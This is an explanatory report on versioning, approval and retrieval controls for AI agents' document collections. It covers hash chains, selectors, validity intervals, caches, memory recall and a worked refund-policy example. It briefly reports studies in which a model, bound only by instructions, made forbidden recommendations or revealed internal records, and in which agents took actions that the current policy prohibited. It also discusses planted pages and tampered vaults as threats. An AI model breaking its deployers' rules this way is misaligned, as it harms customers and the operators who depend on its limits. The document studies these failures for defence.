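A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. ContextNest uses SHA-256, a standard method that produces a completely different code if even one character changes. For each version $n$ of a document, the software computes a content hash $c_n$ from the text and then a chain hash

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1} : c_n : n : e_n : t_n)$$

where $e_n$ is the editor and $t_n$ the time of the edit. Each chain hash includes the one before it. The first version has no predecessor, so a fixed phrase takes the place of $h_0$.

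Suppose the vendor policy has two versions. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Version | Limit | Content hash | Chain hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 3f9a | c81e |
| 2 | 50 | 77b0 | 5d24 |

While version 1 was in force, an employee approved a supplier with a score of 75. Before an audit, the employee changes the limit in the old text to 80. The auditor runs the verification command, which recomputes the content hash and gets e602 instead of 3f9a.

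The employee could replace the stored 3f9a with e602, but then version 1's chain hash comes out as 19af instead of c81e. Replacing that as well changes version 2's chain hash, so to hide one edit the employee has to rewrite every later entry. Falsifying a date or editor's name breaks the chain in the same way.

The employee can do that, because anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash in a fraction of a second without a password or secret key. After the employee rewrites both entries, the history is false but consistent. Each checkpoint also contains the chain hashes of all published documents and is linked to the previous checkpoint, so there is more to rewrite, but an employee who can change the whole vault can rewrite the checkpoints too.

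Sulpovar and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access can alter both contents and hashes, but they still treat such changes as detectable in their threat model. The changes are detectable only if someone has kept an earlier hash outside the vault. The company could email the latest checkpoint hash to its auditor every evening. That hash would cover the entire vault, and the employee couldn't change the auditor's copy.

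It is less clear how well the chain protects approvals. Sulpovar and colleagues write that approvals are entries in the same history and have the same protection. But the formula has a field for the editor and none for the approver, and they don't explain where the approver's name is recorded.

Even a perfect chain can only detect tampering, not prevent it. An agent could read the altered policy and approve a vendor before anyone ran the check. A planned experiment includes checking each document just before an agent reads it. It also includes the main test of detection, in which researchers will tamper with a vault in six ways. They expect to catch the first five every time but make no prediction for the sixth, a coordinated edit to two related documents.

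The threat model also excludes approved errors. If the steward publishes a limit of 500 instead of 50, the hashes will preserve the mistake, and the audit record will show that the agent read an approved document.

### Selection by fixed rules

ContextNest can find documents by their properties instead of comparing meanings or counting shared words. A query called a selector specifies those properties. For example, "#vendor + #policy" returns every published document with both tags. Other operators combine two sets of documents or subtract one from the other. At a given checkpoint, the same selector always returns the same documents.

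This removes an advantage that attackers have in ordinary search. A planted page gains nothing by repeating the agent's question, because the selector ignores the text. The attacker would have to give the page the right tags and get it published.

But selectors depend on good tagging. If someone tags the vendor policy "#supplier", the selector above will always miss it. The agent also has to turn a question in ordinary language into the right tags. When a question doesn't fit the tags, ContextNest can pass the search to a conventional system that indexes only published documents. Sulpovar and colleagues recommend combining the two methods.

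### The test with outdated versions

Sulpovar and colleagues tested selectors on a small set of invented technical documents. They wrote outdated versions of six of the documents. Each outdated version contradicted the current one on five facts, and the researchers asked one question about each fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the answers.

The selector was compared with two keyword searches, one covering old and current versions together and the other covering only published documents. The last column of the table gives the average amount of text the model received per question.

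| Method | Correct answers | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | 29 of 30 (97%) | 215 |
| Keyword search, all versions | 28 of 30 (93%) | 655 |
| Keyword search, published only | 27 of 30 (90%) | 725 |

The selector's lead is only one or two answers, which could easily be due to chance. In an earlier test of 10 questions, with no outdated versions in the collection, keyword search got nine right and the selector got eight. Across both tests, the selector answered 37 of 40 questions correctly, and keyword search of published documents answered 36 correctly.

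When the collection included old versions, keyword search led to two wrong answers, and an outdated document caused one of them. In that case, the question was which format a company's software should use to report errors. The search returned the archived standard, and the model confidently described the old format.

The other error was a retrieval failure unrelated to versions. For a question about what defines a "SEV1" incident, keyword search returned three irrelevant documents, and the model correctly reported that they didn't contain the answer. The selector found the right document because its tags named the subject. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would choose those tags itself.

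Keyword search's score fell by one answer when the old versions were removed, although removing them should have helped. With so few questions, the drop probably means little, but the experiment doesn't show that approval improved the answers from an ordinary search. That is a problem for ContextNest, because its designers recommend a combination close to a search of published documents. Murshed's much larger *StaleBench* test is better evidence that old versions do harm.

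The reduction in tokens is clearer, but it may have little to do with approval. Keyword search always returned three documents, while the selector probably returned one in most cases. Sulpovar and colleagues didn't test a keyword search limited to one document, which would use about as few tokens but might miss more answers.

### Does the same question return the same documents?

Another experiment tested whether a search gives consistent results. Sulpovar and colleagues generated 1,060 documents from ten templates, wrote 50 questions and ran each search 20 times. They compared the results by Jaccard similarity, the number of documents that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

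$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two searches each return three documents and have two in common, they return four different documents in total, so their similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Identical sets have a similarity of 1.

The selector and keyword search scored a similarity of 1 on every question. A vector index returned different sets of documents across runs for 40 of the 50 questions, with a mean similarity of 0.611. Each search returned three documents, so two runs of the same question shared about two on average. For the worst question, the mean similarity was 0.210, or at most about one shared document.

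The experiment used a common type of index called HNSW, which links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links instead of checking every vector. The links depend on the order in which the software adds the documents. The researchers rebuilt the index with the documents in a new order after every five searches, and rotated among the resulting indexes. They also used a fast setting that considers few candidates. A company may well rebuild its index from time to time, but the experiment doesn't show that an unchanged index gives different results for 80% of questions.

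Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, found much greater consistency when they fixed the settings that govern random choices and reused the same vectors. They built each index five times, and every type they tested, including HNSW, returned the same documents in the same order each time.

Changes to the collection had a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, about a fifth of the original top 50 results fell out of the top 50. Changing the embedding model had an even larger effect, as any two of the three models they compared had only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results in common.

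An investigator therefore can't count on repeating a search months later, even if the software is consistent. Sulpovar and colleagues argue that a search with variable results can't support an audit, but their own design logs the documents each search returns, whichever search software a company uses. If the log names the versions and the vault still has them, the investigator can read what the search returned without repeating it.

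Misha Sulpovar, the lead author, works for PromptOwl, the company that owns ContextNest, and has a financial interest in it. The paper discloses this, and the company has released the software, documents and questions so that others can repeat the tests. Nobody outside the project appears to have published a test of ContextNest.

### Validity dates for a detector's procedures

ALICE is an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Its Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) detects when particles collide and signals the rest of the experiment to record data. If FIT fails, ALICE can't collect physics data, so operators watch it around the clock and follow written procedures when an alarm sounds. The proposed assistant would search those procedures and past incident reports, then suggest what to do.

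The plan sets stricter rules for admitting documents than most company wikis do. Mermer and colleagues would consider only sources that ALICE already uses officially. FIT experts would give each new document a type, tags for the equipment it concerns, and a validity interval (the period during which it applies). When a new procedure replaced an old one, they would remove the old one or mark it obsolete.

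A validity interval would provide the effective date that ContextNest lacks. If a procedure is valid from time $a$ until time $b$, the assistant should use it at time $t$ only when

$$a \le t < b$$

Experts could approve a procedure for new electronics weeks before installation, and the assistant would switch to it on the right day. They may not know a procedure's end date when they approve it, so somebody would then have to add the date later.

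The plan doesn't specify whether the search would exclude documents outside their validity intervals. Each passage would carry an identifier, a version and a timestamp, which the operator would see with the answer, but these labels don't include the interval. Leaving it out could matter a lot, because Ahmed and colleagues found that models handled outdated guidance much better when they saw an explicit end date. Removing an obsolete procedure also seems safer than marking it, since an agent may still follow a document marked as retired.

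The assistant would search versioned snapshots, which are dated copies of the whole collection, and a log would record changes to the collection. After a bad suggestion, an investigator could find out which procedures were available at the time. But a snapshot goes out of date as soon as somebody revises a procedure. The plan calls for periodic updates but doesn't say how often, and an urgent safety correction shouldn't have to wait for the next update.

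Past incident reports need special care. A report that an operator fixed an alarm by restarting a circuit board remains accurate, but perhaps nobody approved the restart as a general remedy. It could help if the assistant used the document type to treat procedures as instructions and reports only as background.

During the pilot, operators would rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the team would measure how quickly they diagnosed faults. Neither measure would reliably reveal outdated advice, because an operator who knew only the old procedure might rate it as correct. The team could also count how many answers cited a procedure outside its validity interval.

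The assistant would at first only give advice. Later it could propose certain commands, but an operator would have to confirm each one, and separate software would check that the equipment was in a safe state. CERN EP Newsletter's *Online use of AI within ALICE* (June 2026) still described AI help for operators and on-call experts as a goal.

### A register of approved facts

Ahn and Kim built an agent that answers investors' questions about 25 Korean companies. Its source register lists every document the agent's facts may come from. Each entry gives the company concerned, the document's location and status, how the agent may use it, and a code for checking that the file hasn't changed.

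Software extracts possible facts from registered documents, and the agent can use a fact only after it has been promoted to an approved claim linked to its source. For example, one approved claim is that Samsung Electronics' 2024 revenue was 300.9 trillion won. The system had 113 approved claims.

A short claim is easier to check than a 40-page policy. Because each claim links to its source, a company that revised its vendor policy could list every claim taken from the old version and review each one. But a claim can lose its context. For example, "The highest acceptable risk score is 50" might omit an exception for emergency suppliers that appears two paragraphs later in the policy.

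The main test used 30 questions that together required 109 references to approved claims, and the system found all 109. The test was fairly easy because each question came with a list of the claims it needed. The software also caught all seven deliberate faults, such as a missing source link.

Three language models then answered each of the 30 questions three times, producing 270 answers. Every answer passed the checks that the software enforced itself, such as the ban on investment recommendations, but only 198 passed all the checks. Eighteen lacked the references to approved claims that the software had selected. An approved list controls what a model receives, but the model can still fail to cite it properly.

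Enforcing rules in software worked much better than written instructions alone. With only instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rules every time in 30 trials designed to provoke a violation, either by making a recommendation or revealing internal records. When software checked the answer and replaced it if necessary, no violation reached the reader. A company should therefore use software to exclude unapproved documents instead of asking the agent to ignore them.

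None of these tests checked whether the approved claims were true. A wrong revenue figure with a valid link to its source would have passed.

### Right answers from the wrong documents

An agent can reach the right decision while relying on a document that has no authority. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested this with five invented workplace decisions, each repeated three times. An ordinary retrieval system chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six it cited documents that didn't govern the decision, such as a research note in a case about biometric data. A test that checked only the actions would have missed these six errors. All six came from two of the five decisions, so the error rate is very uncertain.

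A record of what each decision relied on also helps when a rule changes. In another test, Salas changed a privacy rule that affected one of the six tasks in approving a vendor. A system called MATRIX, which kept such a record, repeated only that task. A system without one repeated all six as a precaution. Both finished with up-to-date results, but over three runs MATRIX repeated three tasks and the other system repeated 18.

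Strict rules can also block decisions that should go ahead. Salas wrote a rule to stop decisions when a required document was missing and tested it on 30 sets of documents prepared separately from the rule. It blocked all 23 sets that reviewers judged incomplete, but also all seven that they judged complete. Staff would soon look for ways around such a rule, so before enforcing one, a company should count how many complete cases it would stop.

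## One refund policy change followed through an agent's corpus

In this constructed example, an online clothes shop lets customers return goods within 30 days of purchase. On the afternoon of March 20, its managers approve a new policy that cuts the window to 14 days, starting at 00:00 on April 1. Purchases made before April keep the 30-day window. Customers ask the shop's AI agent 200 questions an hour about refunds, day and night, and the agent answers from an index that updates at 02:00 every night.

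### Too early or too late

Suppose the index includes every approved document, regardless of its effective date. The new policy enters the index at 02:00 on March 21, 262 hours before it takes effect. At 200 questions an hour, customers ask 52,400 questions in that time. If the new text has overwritten the old, the agent will tell customers they have 14 days to return an item when they still have 30. If the index holds both texts, the answer may depend on how the customer words the question. Some customers will keep clothes they could have returned, and may never contact the shop about it.

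The shop could instead wait to publish the new policy until midnight on April 1. The index doesn't update until 02:00, so the agent would keep using the old rule for two more hours, in which customers ask 400 questions. An extra index update at midnight would prevent this, but somebody has to remember to arrange it.

Both figures are counts of questions at risk of a wrong answer, and not all of those questions are answered wrongly. In the first two hours of April, nearly everyone asking about something they have already bought is still entitled to 30 days, so an answer based on the old policy is correct for them. Most of the wrong answers go to people who ask before they buy.

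### The date of purchase

A filter that picks the policy in force on the day of the question would avoid the early error but would fail later in April. The table compares three ways of choosing a version when the new policy is in the index from March 21.

| Question asked | Date of purchase | Correct window | Newest version | Version in force on the day of the question | Version in force on the date of purchase |
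|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 25 | March 10 | 30 days | Wrong | Right | Right |
| March 25 | April 2 (planned) | 14 days | Right | Wrong | Right |
| April 10 | March 25 | 30 days | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| April 10 | April 5 | 14 days | Right | Right | Right |

The customer who bought a coat on March 25 can return it until April 24. On April 10, both simpler methods would lead the agent to refuse a refund the shop owes.

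The agent should therefore use the version whose validity interval contains the date of purchase. The CERN assistant needs the date of the alarm, but a refund depends on an earlier event. With this filter, the shop can put the new policy in the index as soon as it is approved. A shopper who asks on March 25 about a purchase planned for April 2 then gets the right answer, and neither the 262 hours nor the two hours does any harm.

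The agent needs to know the date of purchase, which it can usually find in the order. If someone asks about refunds in general, it should give both rules and the date that separates them. A customer may also assume the old rule and ask, "How do I use my 30 days?" about something bought on April 5. *STALE* (2026), a test of agent memory, found that models are easily misled by questions that take an outdated fact for granted, even when they can recognise that it is outdated. It would be safer for ordinary software to calculate the last day for a return and give that date to the agent.

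The shop has to keep the 30-day policy in the agent's index through April 30, because someone who buys on March 31 can return the item until then. After that, only staff handling disputes should need it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho that similarly keeps old versions for audits but leaves them out of searches unless someone asks for them.

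### Copies outside the index

The filter controls only what the agent finds in the index. By April, the 30-day rule exists in several other places.

| Copy | Example | Can the shop recall it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks in the index | Passages from the 30-day policy | Yes, by document and version number |
| Cached answers | "You have 30 days to return it." | Yes, if each answer is stored with its source version. Otherwise the shop has to clear them all. |
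| Help page | "Free returns for 30 days" | Yes on its own site, but not in other sites' copies |
| Summaries | A one-page guide to shop policies, written by software for the agent | Yes, if the shop knows which documents went into it |
| The agent's saved notes | "Refund window: 30 days" | Only if the notes record their sources |
| Customers' emails and screenshots | A chat from March | No |

The help page is the easiest to forget because the marketing team may own it. Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot and its web page gave different refund rules.

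Cached answers are stored for reuse, which saves time and money. *Local-Splitter* (2026) describes a method in which software turns each new question into a vector and compares it with earlier questions. If one is similar enough, the software sends the stored answer without calling the main model or searching the index, so the date filter has no effect. Someone who asks about a jacket on April 3 could get an answer that the agent wrote about a coat in March.

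The usual safeguard is an expiry time. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, set it by estimating the chance that an answer has gone out of date. They fetched web pages repeatedly over a week and calculated how quickly different kinds of information change. For company facts and policies, they estimated a half-life of 16 days, meaning that a page has an even chance of changing in that time. For an answer stored $t$ days ago, their formula then gives

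$$P(\text{stale}) = 1 - 2^{-1.5t/16}$$

They use the factor of 1.5 to allow for answers going out of date faster than single pages. Their software stops reusing an answer when this probability passes 10%, which takes about 39 hours. At the shop, an answer stored just before midnight on March 31 could stay in use until the afternoon of April 2. Customers ask about 7,800 questions in that time, although only some would match a stored answer.

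The shop knows exactly when its own rule will change, so it should clear all cached refund answers at midnight on April 1. An estimate makes sense for other people's websites because they change without notice. *KumbhDoot* (2026), a design for a public information assistant at mass gatherings, has most of what a controlled copy needs. Its approved content has a source, a validity interval and a revocation status, and its cache holds approved answers. If each cached answer also had the validity interval of its source, software could delete the answer when that interval ends.

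The shop should avoid caching answers such as "Yes, you can still return it", because the correct answer depends on when the customer bought the item.

### Recalling summaries and notes

Deleting the refund policy doesn't delete the data that software has derived from it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, finds that deleting a record usually changes one copy and leaves the summaries and vectors made from it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls forgetting the least-measured part of agent memory, because a test can confirm that an agent remembers what it should without checking whether deleted facts still affect its answers.

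Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, changed or deleted source material and then checked the summaries, stored outputs and learned procedures built on it. After corrections, which resemble a policy change, six existing memory systems left 77% to 90% of the affected items in use. The researchers' own method, MemoRepair, withdraws everything that came from the changed source, builds replacements, and puts back only those that pass a set of checks. It left none of the affected items in use, which the design guarantees as long as the system has a complete record of what each item was derived from.

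Recall is unreliable if that record is incomplete. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of its links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% raised this to 61.8%. One missing link can probably leave a whole chain of later notes in use. Recall also removes some useful memory. In one set of tasks, MemoRepair replaced 45% of the items it might have rebuilt after corrections, and in another it replaced 33%. The rest stayed withdrawn.

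Some notes based on the old policy are still correct, though. "The coat bought on March 25 can come back until April 24" comes from the 30-day policy and is still correct in April. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* reports a test in which only 682 of 2,630 stored conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. A language model linked each conclusion only to the facts that supported it. With the longest chains of reasoning, following these links from the corrected fact reached about half of the dependent conclusions but at least 95% of the wrong ones. Following the same number of randomly chosen links reached only about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

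An incomplete record can therefore be good enough if the missing links are irrelevant. But this test used invented yes-or-no facts joined by fixed rules, and a shop's notes are much less tidy. For refund rules, it seems safer to record every source and accept some unnecessary checking.

If notes don't record their sources, software has to recognise from the wording which ones concern the refund policy. Murshed tested how well software can match statements about the same fact. A method that looked for exact names put the current version first for 97.2% of questions when every statement used the full name. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. Better name matching recovered much of the loss, but phrases such as "returns", "money back" and "the 30-day thing" may be harder to match than names.

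According to *MemShift* (2026), only one memory format, MIF, can record the version of a source document. The field is optional, and no rule makes a note invalid when that version changes. Summaries are somewhat easier to handle because there are fewer of them. *Stashbird* (2026) describes a memory system that removes affected summaries from search until software has rewritten them.

### Rereading the policy instead

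The shop could avoid much of this work by having the agent write "see refund policy" in its notes instead of the refund window. Chu (2026), in *When Evidence Changes*, compared rereading with repairing notes, using hospital records in which one medicine's strength had changed. Both models tested gave the new strength for all 13 patients when they reread the current records. With repaired notes, they did so for eight or nine. With unrepaired notes, they never gave the new strength and gave the old one for eight patients.

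In every failure with repaired notes, the model received text containing the new strength but left it out of its answer. With rereading, the models also omitted other medicines more often. When Chu counted only answers that included the new strength and every other medicine, the difference between the methods was too small to rule out chance. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

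The results on token use are clearer. On short records, keeping and repairing notes used about four times as many tokens in total as rereading. When the records grew to about 10,000 tokens, notes used fewer tokens than rereading everything, but rereading only the permitted sources used fewer still. A refund policy is about a page long and has one official source, so rereading it for each question should use few tokens.

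### What the model remembers from training

The shop's help page was public, so the model may have seen an older version in training, perhaps from a time when the window was 60 days. Recalling stored copies can't remove that version from the model. Zhao and colleagues tried to make a small model stop using outdated material it had learned in training. Withdrawing the stored items raised the share of that material the model suppressed only from 8.7% to 12.5%, while editing the model itself raised it to 85.7%. A shop that rents a model over the internet usually can't edit it.

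*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes software that checks a model's draft statements without changing the model's knowledge. It compares each statement with approved evidence and stops it if the evidence is missing or out of date. The rules cover statements about the agent and its user, such as "You asked me to share this", but the shop could apply the same idea to refund windows. In 24 hand-written cases, the software allowed all five supported statements and let none of the 19 unsupported ones through without qualification. These cases didn't involve a language model, so they don't show how well the software would recognise a refund claim in ordinary prose.

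The risk is probably greatest when the search finds nothing, because the model then has only its memory. The shop could require a retrieved policy for every answer about refunds and send the question to a person when there isn't one.

### Factory practices applied to the shop

**Approval** still applies. The approver should check the dates as well as the text, because entering March 1 as the effective date instead of April 1 would deny refunds to customers for a month. Nobody could approve every note an agent writes, but software can control where notes come from. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that accepts only notes with a valid signature from a permitted source, so the model can't save its own unverified statements as facts. In a test, it blocked all 100 unauthorised notes and accepted all 200 authorised ones. However, it doesn't check whether a note is still in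 force, so it would accept a note taken from the official policy on March 30 even after the new policy took effect on April 1.

The factory practice of issuing **controlled copies** needs adapting for an agent. A factory issues a copy when somebody asks for one, but the shop's software makes one whenever it stores an answer or the agent saves a note. The software therefore has to record the source document, version and validity dates with each copy. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a memory system that links each stored fact to the original text, so that people can check, revise or erase it. With similar links, the shop could list every copy of the 30-day rule in March and confirm on April 1 that each one has been replaced, removed or limited to earlier purchases.

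**Withdrawal** also needs changing. A factory removes the old procedure at once, but the shop needs both refund rules during April. On April 1, it has to restrict the old policy to earlier purchases, and in May it has to remove it. For notes that don't say which purchases they cover, the shop should follow the factory's order and withdraw them before making replacements. When Zhao and colleagues skipped the initial withdrawal, the repair took about half as long, but every affected item stayed in use until the repair was finished.

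**Training** has no direct equivalent for an agent. An operator learns a new procedure once and then works partly from memory, but the agent can read the current policy for every question. Between approval and the effective date, the shop can try the four questions in the table above on a test copy of the agent, with the clock set to the relevant dates. Staff who take over difficult conversations still need ordinary training.

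**Workstation clearance** carries over well from factories to agents, because software can remove the wrong documents before every answer, whereas in a factory a person has to check the bench. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested this with pairs of policies, one revoked and one current. Two of the five memory systems returned both policies, one by default and the other with its usual filter switched off. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first in every scenario. In 43.1% of trials, agents then took the action that the current policy prohibited. Instructing them to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%. When software removed the revoked policy before the agents read anything, they took the prohibited action in none of 1,620 trials.

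Clearance works only if the old policy has a mark that software can read. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as ordinary text, three of the five systems never marked the old one as revoked, and the other two did so in four and six of nine scenarios. An early version of the researchers' filter inferred which policy was older from the order of the search results. With one system, it removed the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of prohibited actions from 0% to 100%. Even a correct "revoked" mark would be too broad for the shop, because it would hide the 30-day policy from the customer who bought a coat on March 25.

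A policy can also change during a conversation. If a customer starts chatting at 23:50 on March 31 and buys something at 00:10, the agent's context still contains the 30-day policy. The software should fetch the policy again for each question instead of reusing what it found earlier.

**Periodic review** carries over to documents, but reviewing 5,000 of them every two years means about ten each working day. The agent's notes need more frequent checks because they can go wrong without any policy change. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote a user's cosmetics brand as a "store" in its notes, then named a neighbour's brand when asked about cosmetics. A later update deleted 86 of its notes and left five. The shop could give every note an expiry date, so the agent has to return to the source.

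**External documents** need closer control than they get in a factory. The shop's answers may depend on a delivery company's rules for returned parcels, which the company can change on its web page at any time. Software can check with a website whether a page has changed, but Mansoor and colleagues found that only 11.3% of servers gave the standard reply for an unchanged page. The shop would do better to save a dated copy and compare it with the live page every night. A person should approve any change in substance before the agent uses it.

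### The cost of waiting for approval

Suppose the shop's agent uses 5,000 documents and each one changes every 200 days on average. That makes 25 changes a day. If approval takes ten days, the number of changes waiting at any time is about

$$\frac{5{,}000}{200} \times 10 = 250$$

or 5% of the collection. Halving the approval time would halve the queue. If each change takes half an hour to review, the shop needs 12.5 hours of reviewing a day, or nearly two full-time staff.

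Only some of the 250 documents are wrong. The old refund policy is still correct while the new one waits for approval, so the only risk is that the managers miss their planned date. But the agent will keep giving customers a wrong telephone number for ten days after somebody notices the mistake.

This is the main argument for fast, open editing, in which any staff member can correct a page and the agent uses the new text at once. The people who notice an error often know the right answer. A slow process also tempts them to work around it, as it does in a factory.

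Open editing lets new mistakes through, so the comparison depends on how common they are and how long they last. Suppose every change is meant to correct an error, and reviewers catch every bad edit. Let $e$ be the share of edits that introduce a mistake and $m$ the average number of days before someone fixes it. Approval leaves 25 × 10 documents wrong at any time, while open editing leaves 25 × $e$ × $m$. Open editing therefore leaves fewer wrong documents when

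$$e \times m < 10$$

If one edit in 20 is bad and takes 40 days to fix, $e \times m$ is 2, and open editing leaves 50 wrong documents instead of 250. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, which further strengthens the case for open editing.

But the formula counts every wrong document equally. If someone types "140 days" instead of "14 days" in the refund policy at midnight, the agent will answer 1,600 questions before staff arrive at 08:00, and the shop may have to honour what the agent told customers. The formula also treats bad edits as accidents. An attacker who can edit freely will choose the page where a false statement benefits them most and word it so that nobody notices.

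### Stricter control where errors are costly

The shop doesn't need one rule for all 5,000 documents. PIC/S would let drug makers match the depth of their controls to the risk, and most changes to a shop's documents probably carry little risk. Mansoor and colleagues had a language model check 396 changes to web pages, and only 34.3% affected the correctness of an answer. The model was small, and web pages have banners and view counters that company policies don't, so the share could be quite different for a shop. Still, the result suggests that requiring full approval for every edit would waste a lot of reviewers' time.

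Suppose the shop requires approval only for changes to the 500 documents that set refund windows, prices, discounts and limits on what the agent may do. If these change as often as the rest, 25 changes will be waiting at any time instead of 250. Staff can edit the other 4,500 documents directly, and someone can check a sample each week. With fewer changes to review, approval should also take less than ten days.

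Sorting whole documents by risk can miss a high-risk fact repeated on a low-risk page. A page about gift wrapping, for example, might mention that customers can return gifts within 30 days. Anyone can edit that page, and it is easy to overlook when the refund policy changes. Before April 1, the shop should search all 5,000 documents for statements of the refund window and replace them with links to the policy. Software could also flag any open page that states a number of days for returns.

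Suspending a document should be easier than changing it. Any member of staff who finds a serious error in an approved policy could suspend it immediately. Until someone approved a correction, the agent would pass questions about the policy to a person and must not use an older version. A mistaken suspension would take up some staff time, but a wrong refund policy left in use for ten days would affect 48,000 questions.

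Research gives little guidance on which documents should require approval for edits. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering. Twelve of the papers proposed defences, but only two dealt with operations, and the review found the research weak on protecting agents' lasting memory. The shop could get its own values of $e$ and $m$ for each type of document by logging every edit for three months, counting how many needed correction, and measuring how long the mistakes lasted. It could then require approval where the likely cost of mistakes exceeded the cost of waiting.
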